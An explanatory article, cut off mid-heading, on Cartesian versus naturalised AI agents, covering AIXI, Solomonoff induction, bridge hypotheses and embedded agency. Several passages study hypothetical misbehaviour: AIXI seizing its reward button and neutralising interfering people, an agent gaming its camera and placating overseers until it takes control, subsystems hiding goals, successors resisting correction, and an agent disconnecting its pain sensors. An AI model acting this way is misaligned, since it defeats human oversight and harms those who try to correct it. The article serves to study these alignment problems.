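# Self-reference and self-modification in embedded agents: Cartesian and naturalised designs

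## What Cartesian and naturalised agents are

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions, and its environment is everything it acts on and receives information from. Most mathematical theories of ideal agents assume a boundary between the two that only actions and percepts cross. A percept is the observation and reward that the agent receives at one step. No existing machine has such a boundary, because its hardware is part of the world. A power cut stops it, a technician can rewrite its memory, and its own actuators may reach the computer that controls them. Such an agent is called embedded. A model that keeps the boundary is called Cartesian, or dualistic, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate things that act on each other. A naturalised design drops the boundary, and its hypotheses represent the agent's own computation as one more process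 within the world.

The best-known Cartesian model is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places "Universal AI", the theory that grew up around AIXI, at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence and calls it theoretically well understood. However, researchers have argued for more than a decade over whether a model that separates the agent from its environment in this way can guide the construction of a physical machine.

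### Alice and Everett

Bensinger (2014), in *Bridge Collapse*, explains the Cartesian picture with two Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. One machine, Alice, is the agent. The other, Everett, stands for everything else that affects Alice's success. Each machine has an input tape, a work tape and an output tape. They take turns, and what each machine writes as output appears on the other's input tape.

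The set-up goes back to Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). In each cycle, the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept. The agent and the environment are both machines, and each has a work tape that the other cannot access. The agent does its thinking on its work tape, so this restriction makes up most of the Cartesian assumption.

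Suppose Alice begins with four hypotheses about Everett and gives each the same probability. Alice writes a 1, and Everett answers with a 1.

| Hypothesis about Everett | Before | Predicted reply to a 1 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) always writes 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) always writes 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (c) copies its input | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (d) writes the opposite of its input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

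Hypotheses (a) and (d) predicted a 0, so the reply eliminates them. Hypotheses (b) and (c) both predicted the 1 with certainty, so their weights stay equal and are now 1/2 each. If Alice's goal is to receive as many 1s as possible, it will keep writing 1 forever, since both remaining hypotheses predict a 1 in return. Writing a 0 would distinguish (b) from (c), but knowing which is true would not help Alice receive more 1s.

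All four hypotheses are rules for what Everett writes, given what Alice has written. A longer list of such rules would let Alice cope with a wider range of Everetts, but Bensinger objects to the form of the rules themselves. A physical machine that believed this model would assume that its surroundings cannot affect it undetected, edit its program or force it to halt. But a volcano would harm a robot by damaging its hardware, not by sending it unhelpful symbols. In a more realistic version of the story, Everett reads Alice's bit and can then do anything, including write on Alice's work tape. In the most realistic version, Alice is a subsystem of Everett, subject to the same laws as the rest of Everett.

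### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Alice's four hypotheses were an arbitrary choice. Ray Solomonoff, in work from the 1960s, proposed a list that leaves out no computable pattern. Take a universal Turing machine *U*, one that can run any program, and let fair coin flips write its program. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program *p* is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. The probability of seeing a string of symbols *x* is then the sum of these chances over every program that would produce it:

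$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here ℓ(*p*) is the length of *p*, and the sum includes every program whose output begins with *x* (the star stands for any continuation). A 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. The predicted probability of a next symbol is the probability of *x* followed by that symbol, divided by the probability of *x*. Because some programs stop producing output, the probabilities of the possible next symbols may add up to less than 1, which makes ξ a semimeasure rather than an ordinary probability distribution.

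This is Solomonoff induction, and its appeal rests on a bound that Hutter sets out for sequences generated by a computable rule. The error at each step is the square of 1 minus the probability that ξ gave to the symbol that actually came next. Over the whole infinite sequence, these errors add up to at most ½ ln 2 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence, or about 347 for a rule that fits into 1,000 bits. Because the total is finite, the errors must approach zero, so the predictions become accurate.

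AIXI adds a decision-maker to this predictor. Its hypotheses are programs *q* for the environment, which take in actions and give out percepts, and each has the weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)). Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write Hutter's rule for choosing an action in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

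The letters *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, *k* is the current step, and *m* is the last step the agent plans for. The rule is easiest to read from the right. The final sum adds the weights of all programs that, given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, output exactly the percepts *o*₁*r*₁ to *o*ₘ*r*ₘ. Steps before *k* have already happened, so any program that contradicts the record is excluded, as (a) and (d) were. The total weight of the remaining programs measures how probable a given future is. The square bracket adds up the rewards in that future. Each sum over *o* and *r* averages over the possible percepts at a step, and each "max" reflects the assumption that the agent will pick its best action when that step comes. The "arg max" at the front returns the currently available action that begins the best plan. The weights need not add up to 1, because dividing them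 all by the same number would not change which action is chosen.

Hutter argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but says its major drawback is that no program can compute its actions exactly. A program can give answers that eventually settle on the right action, but nobody running it could tell when they had settled.

His computable relative of AIXI, AIXItl, works under two limits, a program length *l* and a running time *t* per step. Its algorithm runs as follows:

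1. Write out every string up to a chosen proof length and read each as a proof in a formal logic. Keep the programs for which some string proves that the program never claims a higher expected reward than it would in fact obtain, measured by AIXI's own weighting.
2. Discard every program longer than *l*.
3. At each step, run all the remaining programs. Each proposes an action and claims an expected reward. Stop any program that exceeds time *t* and set its claim to zero.
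4. Carry out the action of the program with the highest claim.

Step 1 prevents a program from being selected because it overstates its expected reward. By Hutter's ordering, which compares agents by the rewards they can justify claiming, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. Each step takes about *t*·2^*l* of computing time, and checking the proofs, which is done only once, takes even longer. When *l* is only 100 bits, the factor 2^*l* is already about 10^30.

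### Why the agent is missing from its own hypotheses

An agent's hypothesis class is the set of possible environments to which it can assign nonzero probability. AIXI's class is very large but does not include AIXI itself. Some exclusion of this kind is unavoidable, because a predictor that does well on every computable sequence must itself be uncomputable. If it were computable, a program could run it, check which symbol it rates as likelier, and output the other one. The program's output would then be a computable sequence on which the predictor favours the wrong symbol every time.

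AIXI has the same problem, because its class contains only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI's own behaviour is harder to compute than that. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that if the environment of one AIXI contains another, the true environment lies outside the class (it is "unrealisable"), so theorems that assume it lies inside no longer apply. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) observe in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that, even with a single agent, AIXI's record of actions and percepts comes from a process outside its class, because AIXI itself chose the actions.

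*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) qualifies the argument from uncomputability. If the agent's lifetime is a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many distinct policies, and the best of them is a finite table that some program could print, although this gives no way to find it. The argument therefore applies fully only to an agent whose lifetime has no fixed limit.

AIXItl is computable, so it needs a different argument, based on time. A step of AIXItl takes about *t*·2^*l*, while each program it runs gets only *t*, so none of them can compute what AIXItl will do by running it. Length is not an obstacle for large *l*, because Hutter's theorem shows that the algorithm's size grows only with the logarithm of its limits. The programs AIXItl runs are candidate policies, not hypotheses about the world, but the same reasoning applies to another agent Hutter describes, whose hypotheses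 are limited to environments of length at most *l* that run within time *t*. That agent needs more than *t*·2^*l* per step, so a world that computed its every step would be too slow to belong to the class. A world that used a shortcut to predict the agent's choices without running it might fit, but such a shortcut is not guaranteed to exist.

This gap is different from the one Bensinger describes. The four-hypothesis Alice is a trivial, computable program, yet it is as Cartesian as AIXI because none of its hypotheses allows Everett to touch the work tape. A designer could also enlarge AIXI's class to include agents as powerful as AIXI, and the result would still be Cartesian if every hypothesis described only what comes down the input channel.

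### Programs that contain their own description

None of this shows that self-reference is impossible. A quine, a program that prints its own text, avoids the endless series of descriptions that a complete self-description seems to need. The same method works in English. Consider the instruction: print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks, "print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks". Following it produces the instruction itself, apart from minor punctuation. The phrase serves once as an order and once as the text the order acts on, so no further description is needed.

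In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem, which implies that for any computable task with a program's text as an input, some program performs that task on its own text. A program can therefore count its own instructions, copy itself or search for proofs about its own behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant use this in a small model of an embedded agent that has to choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. The agent and the universe are separate programs that refer to each other by quining. The universe's program refers to the agent's choice, and the agent searches for proofs about what the universe will pay out for each choice.

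However, a program can have its own source code and still be unable to predict its own behaviour. If it tries to find its next output by simulating itself in full, the simulation starts another simulation, and so on without ever returning an answer. AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses because of how its designer chose them, and other choices are logically possible, though not necessarily easy.

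### Being in the world, knowing it, and changing oneself

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the contrast between Cartesian and naturalised agents with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Demski and Garrabrant say that an agent like her has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it. They warn that these four properties are entangled. For the disputes over AIXI, though, it helps to separate three things that people tend to group together under the word "embedded".

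Whether an agent is embedded depends on where it is, not on what it believes. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalises this by treating the environment as one large computation that also simulates the agent. A chess program on a laptop is embedded, and a robot running AIXItl would be too.

Whether a machine represents itself as embedded depends on its hypotheses, and AIXI's, by construction, do not represent it that way. Wyeth and Hutter, who invented AIXI, call it a Cartesian dualist because it treats its policy as something no event in the environment can overwrite. An agent can have a picture of its own body and still be Cartesian. Bensinger imagines an agent called Cai in a world of coloured tiles, with a map that shows Cai as a black tile in the middle. If Cai's hypotheses concern only which colours it will see next,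 Cai is still Cartesian, because none of them describes a dust cloud replacing the process that does its seeing. To consider that possibility, Cai would need bridge hypotheses, which are revisable beliefs about which physical states correspond to its own perceptions and computations.

A machine can modify itself if its actions can affect its own hardware or software, even if it has no knowledge of itself. For example, a robot arm that knocks loose a cable in its own controller has modified the robot, whether or not the controller's model of the world includes the robot. Self-knowledge also doesn't guarantee the ability to self-modify, since a program may have a complete copy of its source code but no permission to write to the disk.

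An embedded agent is dangerous when it can alter or destroy its own machinery but has no hypotheses in which this happens. The best-known illustration is the anvil problem. An agent that cannot represent the end of its own percepts cannot count the destruction of its hardware as a loss, so it might drop an anvil on its own computer to find out what it would observe next.

Could an agent with this flaw, if it were capable enough in other respects, find and repair it, perhaps by building a successor without it? If not, could its designers fix the model with better training or a wider hypothesis class, and keep the rest of the theory? Or does a safe and competent machine need a new design that treats the agent, from the start, as part of the world it reasons about?

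## The case for building a naturalised agent

The call for a new design comes mainly from people at or close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of advanced AI. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AIXI is the wrong ideal to build toward. Rob Bensinger set out those arguments in a 2014 essay series and added some of his own.

Advocates of naturalised agents object mainly to the form of AIXI's hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a program that takes in actions and outputs percepts. More data changes the weights of these programs, and more computing power lets an approximation of AIXI run more of them, but neither produces a different kind of hypothesis. Bensinger, in *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), therefore calls the flaw structural and says that it would remain even with unlimited computing power. He lists three symptoms: immortalism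 (the inability to represent one's own end, which causes the anvil problem), preference solipsism, and a failure to self-improve.

### Preference solipsism

A preference solipsist is an agent that values only its own internal states or inputs. AIXI fits this description because its formula adds up rewards, and a reward is a number inside the percept. The rest of the world matters to AIXI only as a means of getting that number.

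Designers would try to tie AIXI's reward to something they care about, for example by having a person press a button whenever it does well. With enough data, though, AIXI's best hypotheses will describe the button and the person pressing it. Bensinger expects AIXI to conclude, correctly, that it would get the most reward by seizing the button and neutralising anyone who might interfere.

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes an agent that is rewarded when smiling faces appear in its video feed. A capable agent would probably put a photograph of many smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure it stayed there. Its overseers could punish such attempts, but this might only teach the agent to placate them until it found a way to take control permanently. Designers also can't easily foresee every shortcut. Soares cites an experiment in which Jon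 Bird and Paul Layzell used evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Greater intelligence makes this problem worse because it helps an agent find shortcuts.

However, preference solipsism and Cartesianism are different flaws. In the discussion under his earlier essay, Bensinger agreed that a Cartesian agent could value things beyond its input, such as what is on Everett's work tape, and pointed to Alex Mennen's variant of AIXI, which has preferences about its environment. He still worried that such an agent might misunderstand its own sensors. A paperclip-making agent, for example, might tamper with its camera and mistake the resulting images for a change in the world.

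The designer of a naturalised agent also has to work out how to define a goal about the world. Soares imagines scoring an agent by the amount of diamond it creates, measured as the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, summed over time. Applying this score to a program that simulates the world requires finding the atoms in the program, which may not label them. If the program simulates quantum mechanics, it may contain only an approximate match for "atom". Soares calls this the ontology identification problem. It arises with or without a Cartesian boundary, so preference solipsism is a better argument against rewards than against the boundary.

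### Non-self-improvement

The third symptom concerns physical machines that approximate AIXI, since the ideal AIXI has unlimited computation by definition and has no use for better hardware. AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will choose the best available action at every later step. A machine that plans on this assumption would not expect a faster processor to improve its later choices.

*The Problem with AIXI* argues that giving the machine more information about itself would not fix this. It is a dialogue between Rob, who speaks for Bensinger and Yudkowsky, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia suggests attaching a scanner to AIXItl that sweeps over its transistors and writes a 0 or a 1 on the input tape for each, so that AIXItl could learn in great detail how its circuits behave. Rob accepts that AIXItl could predict the scanner's output. But it would still calculate its future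 actions as though they followed from its present memories, because the equation fixes that link. No reading from the memory cells could lead it to expect that damage to those cells would change what it does.

Xia also proposes rewarding AIXItl whenever it does something to its hardware that looks like an upgrade. Rob replies that it would learn which movements make people press the reward button, but not that an upgrade changes its later decisions and, through them, the world. Its programmers might therefore get only the kinds of upgrade they already knew how to reward, and AIXItl's superior intelligence would help little in finding others.

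Soares describes a game in which an agent's computation has physical effects. The agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but working out how to do it requires reversing a hash (a function designed to be hard to run backwards), which takes a lot of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat, so an agent that overheats gets nothing whichever action it takes.

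Hutter's framework cannot represent this game, because its environments respond only to an agent's actions. In the game, two agents that both output X should receive different rewards if one's computation ran hot and the other's ran cool. An AIXI-like machine that kept overheating might learn that X is never rewarded, but it would treat this as a fact about the box and have no reason to look for a cooler way to do the calculation.

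### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger thinks such a machine lacks beliefs about how its computations relate to physical things. He illustrates this with Cai, an agent whose world is a cellular automaton, a grid in which each tile is white, grey or black and changes according to fixed rules. Cai's sensations, however, are cyan, magenta and yellow. Cai can't use a theory about tiles to predict what it will see next until it adds a rule connecting the two, such as "when the tile on my left is black, the left of my visual field is cyan". The rule is a bridge hypothesis if Cai gives it a probability and can revise it.

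AIXI also has a bridge rule, but only one, and it is fixed. Under this rule, the percept is whatever the environment's program writes on its output tape. A Cai built like AIXI could look for correlations between arrangements of tiles and sequences of colours, but could not consider whether the tile on its left is the same thing as the leftmost part of its visual field.

In a more realistic version of the example, Cai is a block of three by three tiles in the middle of a larger grid, and finer patterns within those tiles carry out its computations. Cai has a sensor on its left side, a motor on its right, and a region that holds its goal, which is to turn as much of the grid grey as possible. Suppose Cai believes that its perceptions occur in the middle-left tile. It can reason that if this tile fails, its beliefs will no longer track the grid, its motor will act on bad information, and fewer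 tiles will turn grey. This gives Cai a reason to protect the tile, even if no programmer listed sensor damage as a danger. Cai can reason in the same way about other changes to itself, including improvements.

| Event | What naturalised Cai can infer | What Cartesian Cai can infer |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor fails | Its actions will be less well informed, so fewer tiles will turn grey | The colours will follow a different pattern |
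| It gains a sensor on top | It will learn about the tiles above and can act on them better | The colours will follow a different pattern |
| Something alters the goal region | It will start to pursue a different goal | It will go on choosing as before |
| An anvil crushes all its tiles | Its percepts and actions will stop, but the grid will carry on | Some sequence of colours will continue |

Bridge hypotheses also let an agent learn from others. Rob cannot say exactly what an unfamiliar hallucinogen would do to him, but he can study its effects on mice and other people. Because he believes that his brain is a similar object, he can apply the results to himself. Rob agrees that AIXI could predict those other brains at least as well, but it has no hypothesis that it is itself a similar object.

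All this depends on Cai's bridge hypotheses being roughly right. If Cai mistakes the middle-right tile for its sensor, it will guard the wrong tile until evidence leads it to correct the mistake.

### A different question about the data

Bensinger calls the attempt to formalise this kind of reasoning "naturalised induction". The Alignment Forum's page *Naturalized Induction* presents it as one approach to the general problems of which hypotheses an AI should be able to consider and how probable it should think each one is before it sees any data.

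AIXI's answer to both comes from asking, in effect, what simple world would send it these data. Bensinger wants an agent to ask what simple world would happen to contain something like itself receiving them. He gives no formula, but the simplest way to write the difference is to compare the starting weights:

$$\text{AIXI: } 2^{-\ell(q)} \qquad\qquad \text{Naturalised agent: } 2^{-(\ell(w)+\ell(b))}$$

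Here *q* is a program that turns actions into percepts, *w* is a description of a whole world, *b* is a bridge rule that locates the agent in that world, and ℓ is length in bits.

Suppose two theories fit Cai's data equally well. The first needs 300 bits for its laws and 20 for its bridge rule, for a total of 320. The second has simpler laws, at 250 bits, but needs a 100-bit bridge rule full of exceptions about when grey looks cyan, for a total of 350. The first theory is then 2^30, or about a billion, times as probable as the second. If the designer had counted each bit of the bridge rule as half a bit, the totals would be 310 and 300, and the second theory would be about a thousand times as probable as the first. An agent's picture of the physical world can therefore depend on how much weight its designer gives to the length of bridge rules, and nobody has shown what the right weight is.

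As a defender of AIXI could point out, *q* may already consist of a simulated world plus code that reads off the signal from one camera in it. In ordinary circumstances, the two agents might well arrive at the same physics. They differ over what happens when the world interferes with the agent. Whatever *q* simulates, it only supplies percepts, and AIXI's formula determines the actions. With *w* and *b*, a hypothesis can also describe a world in which a blow to the agent's hardware changes how it chooses, or in which it receives no percepts at all.

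### Why Yudkowsky links this to self-modification

In the discussion of *Bridge Collapse*, Yudkowsky said he thought the gap between Hutter's AIXI and a clean naturalised design was much smaller than the gap between AIXI and Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that rewrote its own rules of thumb. He worried that systems like Eurisko modify themselves in an ad hoc way, so nobody can specify any property that will survive the changes. Avoiding this requires a cleaner design, and Yudkowsky argued that the design should also be naturalised, because an agent's model of how it works is central to stable self-modification.

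Before an agent edits its own code or replaces one of its chips, it needs to predict how the altered machine will behave, and in particular whether it will still pursue the same goal. This requires a bridge hypothesis, which describes which physical parts carry out which computations. An agent without one can still change itself, but it cannot predict how the change will affect its decisions.

This argument applies only to reliable self-modification. Bensinger thought that an attempt to build a self-improving Cartesian AI would probably fail, though he allowed that a largely automatic evolutionary process might generate successors that worked. Yudkowsky's argument also leaves open whether an accurate self-model would be enough, since an agent might understand its own machinery well and still be unable to show that a smarter version would reason soundly.

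### The four problems of embedded agency

In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant, both at MIRI, broadened the case for building a naturalised agent. They argued that even the basic theory of an agent like Emmy, who lives inside the world she acts on, is missing in four areas, which they regard as parts of one problem.

The first area is decision theory. Alexei, who plays the video game from outside, can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and choose the press with the best result. Emmy's choice is a fact about her world. If she is choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and can deduce that she will take the ten, then the probability that she takes the five is zero, and the usual formula for the expected value of taking the five divides zero by zero.

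The agent that searches for proofs about the two bills has a stranger problem. It takes the $5 bill if it finds a proof that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10 bill. Let P be the sentence "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0".

1. If there were a proof of P, the agent would find it, given enough time, and take the five.
2. P would then be true. The agent would indeed get $5, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the half about the ten would be true as well.
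3. The agent can follow steps 1 and 2 itself, so it can prove that a proof of P would make P true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, anyone who can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence. The agent therefore proves P and takes the five.

Thinking for longer does not help, since it is the long search that turns up the bad proof.

The second area is embedded world-models. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it, let alone a list of them to rule out one by one. Limiting the list to fast programs does not help. Soares notes that the predictor is then too slow to appear in its own hypotheses, so it gives its own existence a probability of zero. Demski and Garrabrant say that Emmy needs to handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what she knows but she has not worked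 out. She also has to combine descriptions at different levels of detail, and to cope when she discovers that her goal refers to things that do not exist as she imagined them.

Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a smarter successor. The first agent chooses the successor's design, but the successor may be able to outwit it. Open problems include how to trust reasoning that is better than one's own, how a successor can learn goals from an inconsistent and less intelligent predecessor, and how to make the successor accept correction when its goals give it a reason to resist.

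Subsystem alignment is about conflict inside a single agent. An agent that wants to save the world may set up a subsystem whose only goal is to make money, and that subsystem may propose plans that secretly destroy the world to make more money. Such conflict can also arise by accident, when a search through a rich enough set of possible solutions finds one that is itself an optimiser, with its own goals and a reason to hide them.

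A physical robot running AIXItl would face these problems too, since it would have parts, a limited size and perhaps successors. It could learn a great deal about its own hardware, but it would not recognise that hardware as the thing doing its reasoning. However, AIXI's boundary with its environment makes the question "what would happen if I did this?" well defined, and a designer who removes the boundary has to find another way to answer it.

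### A slogan or an algorithm?

Near the end of the dialogue, Xia complains that "Let's be more naturalistic" is "a bumper sticker, not an algorithm". Rob answers with bridge hypotheses but admits that the proposal is informal. Xia then points out that nobody has shown mathematically that simple worlds plus simple bridge rules would lead to better results, and that the alternative may have worse flaws that its vagueness hides. Rob calls this a completely reasonable worry but says it doesn't make AIXI any less flawed.

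In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger also concedes that bridge hypotheses are extremely awkward and "a dangling thread". He also warns that drawing a permanent line between them and physical hypotheses is risky, and that a scheme that suits one kind of brain may fail when the agent expands onto new hardware. He keeps them because learning requires both data and beliefs that the data can change. Without a bridge between the two, Cai would collect colour data and then discard it. The only possible alternative he knew of was updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the best overall policy for responding to inputs and does not revise its hypotheses as the inputs arrive. He said he did not understand the theory well enough to judge.

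Soares does more to turn the slogan into a research problem by asking for naturalised equivalents of three parts of Solomonoff's theory: a set of environments, a way of scoring predictions in each, and a weighting over the set.

- **The set of environments:** It should contain only worlds in which the agent's algorithm is running, but there is no agreed definition of what it means for a world to "embed" an algorithm. It must also contain the real world, whose physics may surprise us as it surprised the Newtonians.
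- **The score:** It is unclear whether an agent should get credit for building a new sensor, or for making its surroundings easier to predict.
- **The weighting:** It should favour simple worlds, but simplicity is hard to define over a set of "possible realities" that nobody has yet specified.

Soares had no answers in 2015. One later attempt is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel proposed as a formal theory of naturalised induction. Kosoy explained it on the AXRP podcast in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

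Xia's last objection is that if nobody can do better than AIXI, its limits hardly count as a flaw. Rob replies that humans don't drop anvils on their own heads, so some better way of reasoning probably exists. The human example is weaker evidence than it looks, because people also have inborn fears and careful parents. One reader commented that their children would have been maimed or killed long ago by this kind of mistake if nobody had been watching them. In the same discussion, Bensinger said that a naturalised architecture may be necessary but not sufficient for reasoning well about self-modification, and that an agent would also need things like large, representative data sets.

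## The case for repairing the Cartesian design

Defenders of AIXI need only show that it, or a modest variant of it, would behave as though it believed it was a physical object. Bensinger accepted this standard, writing that AIXItl's behaviour is what ultimately matters and that nobody would need to abandon Solomonoff induction if a crude hack made AIXItl's false beliefs harmless.

Several real people and one fictional character defend the Cartesian design. Hutter's views come from conversations reported by Cole Wyeth, his co-author on AIXI, who has added his own arguments. V_V and Cyan are pseudonymous commenters who debated with Bensinger on the forum LessWrong in 2014. Bensinger, a critic of AIXI, created Xia to defend it in a dialogue, so Xia's arguments are ones he chose to answer.

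### Dualists who wear helmets

According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its own head. His reason is that people historically believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine. V_V argued more fully that people begin with an intuitively dualistic picture of themselves and revise it when they see enough evidence, such as the effects of drugs, injury and illness on thinking. Even those who still believe in a soul seldom stake their lives on it. In the discussion of *The Problem with AIXI*, V_V pointed out that religious people don't drop anvils on their heads to get to heaven. Another commenter replied that most religions with a heaven forbid suicide. V_V answered that a ban on suicide doesn't explain why believers also wear helmets where heavy things might fall, go to hospital when ill, and spend a great deal of money on staying alive.

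Rob, Xia's opponent in the dialogue, draws a different lesson from human dualists. Some of them accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind but expect total destruction to set it free, even though they can conceive of death, which Rob says AIXI cannot. An agent that learns small injuries are bad may therefore still draw the wrong conclusion about a fatal one. A commenter called cromulented added that AIXI is structurally unable to give up its dualism, which may not be true of people. This seriously weakens the analogy, because V_V's dualists become safer by revising their picture of themselves, and AIXI may have no other picture to adopt.

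People also have pain, and one reader answered Wyeth with cases of people who cannot feel it. Some had blinded themselves by poking their eyes to see how others would react, or had died jumping off roofs to impress friends. Others had walked on an injured foot until it turned septic and they lost the leg. These cases count against Hutter's analogy, since they suggest that human dualists survive partly because mistakes hurt. They also count against Bensinger, who had argued that people avoid anvils because they reason as naturalists. Wyeth agreed that including something like pain would be wise, but thought that a sufficiently smart and single-minded agent with the right early experience could do without it.

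### A camera pointed at the robot

Xia denies that AIXI lacks a model of itself. If the simplest program that explains its percepts includes a description of its own hardware, AIXI will adopt that program. On this view, AIXI is short of data, which its designers can supply by pointing sensors, such as the scanner that reads its transistors, at its circuits.

According to Wyeth's summary, Hutter thinks an ordinary camera would let AIXI model its own hardware, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. When people write, they see their own hand and the words it writes. AIXI would likewise watch its arm move and look for programs that explain what it sees.

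That exception matters because it covers the machinery that chooses the agent's actions. A commenter called dankane imagined AIXI discovering a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own actions. AIXI could suspect that BRAIN's outputs, rather than its own, control the robot. To test this, it could make a trivial change to BRAIN so that their outputs differ when little is at stake, and watch which output the robot follows. If the robot follows BRAIN, AIXI has a reason to protect BRAIN, and perhaps to upgrade it so that its outputs come closer to those of an ideal reasoner.

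Bensinger thought this scenario was reasonable, but he thought AIXI would only ever treat BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel or a remote-controlled robot. AIXI would not expect any change to BRAIN to destroy its own percepts or memories, so it would experiment on BRAIN more freely than on something it took to be itself. In reply, dankane said that AIXI could still expect its actions to have no effect if it lost BRAIN, and that this seemed reason enough to be careful.

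The reply works if AIXI can distinguish the action it chose from the action BRAIN carried out. In a physical machine the two are normally the same signal, and they differ only when something interferes. AIXI's conclusion in that case depends on a detail that its definition does not specify. Wyeth has proved a theorem about a variant that handles such interference well.

A commenter called TruePath described a further limit of sensors inside the machine. To test a theory about a memory cell, an agent has to form a plan, and forming the plan may change the cell. Some experiments on oneself are therefore impossible. TruePath took this as a point in favour of the Cartesian boundary. Scientists have learned a great deal by treating their own choice of experiment as free and as irrelevant to the theory under test, and they may have to learn about brains by studying other people's and assuming that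 their own are similar. Rob complains, however, that AIXI cannot make that last assumption.

### Caution before understanding

Perhaps AIXI doesn't need to understand danger if it can be trained to avoid it. Xia proposes lowering its reward a little as it lifts the anvil and raising it as it backs away from the rim of a volcano. Engineers could also make small, safe changes to its hardware, such as holding a magnet to a fuse, and let AIXI see its right arm slow down. Because Solomonoff induction generalises extremely well, Xia expects AIXI to learn about a ninth hazard from eight painful ones.

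Rob accepts that such training would work for some dangers. For example, a robot built to cure cancer can learn to stay away from cliffs. Training is less useful for a robot that rescues climbers, because it has to work at the edge, where one wrong step is fatal and comes without warning. Training is also unreliable against memory damage, which may erase what the robot learned. Rob then raises three broader objections in *The Problem with AIXI*.

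AIXI would learn what its programmers think is deadly, and they may be wrong. If a threat is exotic enough, AIXI might correctly predict that nobody will notice it. It would then expect no punishment and have no reason to avoid the threat.

Rob also argues that small, brief punishments don't teach an agent to fear a permanent loss. Suppose AIXI suspects that there is a heap of reward at the bottom of a cliff. It has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.6 per step, and the heap, if it exists, would raise this to 1, so jumping would gain it 400. If training has led AIXI to expect a single punishment of 10 when there is no heap, after which life goes on as before, it will jump whenever it thinks the heap is more than about 2.4% likely. But if there is no heap, the jump would actually destroy the robot and lose it all 600 of its remaining reward, so it should jump only if the heap is more than 60% likely.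 To produce the same caution by training, the programmers would have to make AIXI expect a punishment of 600. Xia is willing to do this with a series of increasing punishments. Rob worries that fear of the huge punishment would dominate everything AIXI did, and that the plan relies on people tricking an excellent predictor into expecting something that will not happen.

Finally, AIXI may notice that a person's hand moves towards the punishment button just before each punishment. It would suspect that the punishments stop when the person leaves, and it would go to the edge at the first opportunity and find that it was right.

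Wyeth's proposal to put pain sensors in the robot's body helps with this last difficulty, since the sensors are always present. AIXI could respond to them long before it worked out what they meant, and nobody would have to define "its body" in code. But the sensors would detect only the kinds of damage their designers had thought of, and AIXI could learn to disconnect the sensors.

Xia's more drastic idea is to start AIXI off in a simulated hell. AIXI might then expect to return there if anything destroyed its body, and would act like an agent that fears death. Rob answers that if the fear is strong enough that AIXI never tests this false belief, it may spread to harmless things. If AIXI does test it, he says, AIXI may work out that people once put it in a hell chamber and that this has nothing to do with anvils.

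The commenter Peterdjones thought Bensinger was asking for too much. Pain is imperfect, yet it keeps most people from doing anything suicidally stupid, and an AIXI that destroyed itself would waste money without threatening anyone else. It would probably also run on a large server farm and act through a remote-controlled body, so an anvil dropped on the body would leave the mind intact. Bensinger replied that the cause of an error matters as well as its frequency. A newborn who drops an anvil lacks data, and more data will help. AIXI would drop one because its starting probabilities are skewed, and a self-improving machine that reduced its ignorance would not necessarily correct its bias. Peterdjones's standard seems right for a robot in a fixed job under supervision. It is much less reassuring for a machine meant to redesign itself, because its trainers cannot train it on changes that nobody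 has thought of yet.

### A body inside the simulation

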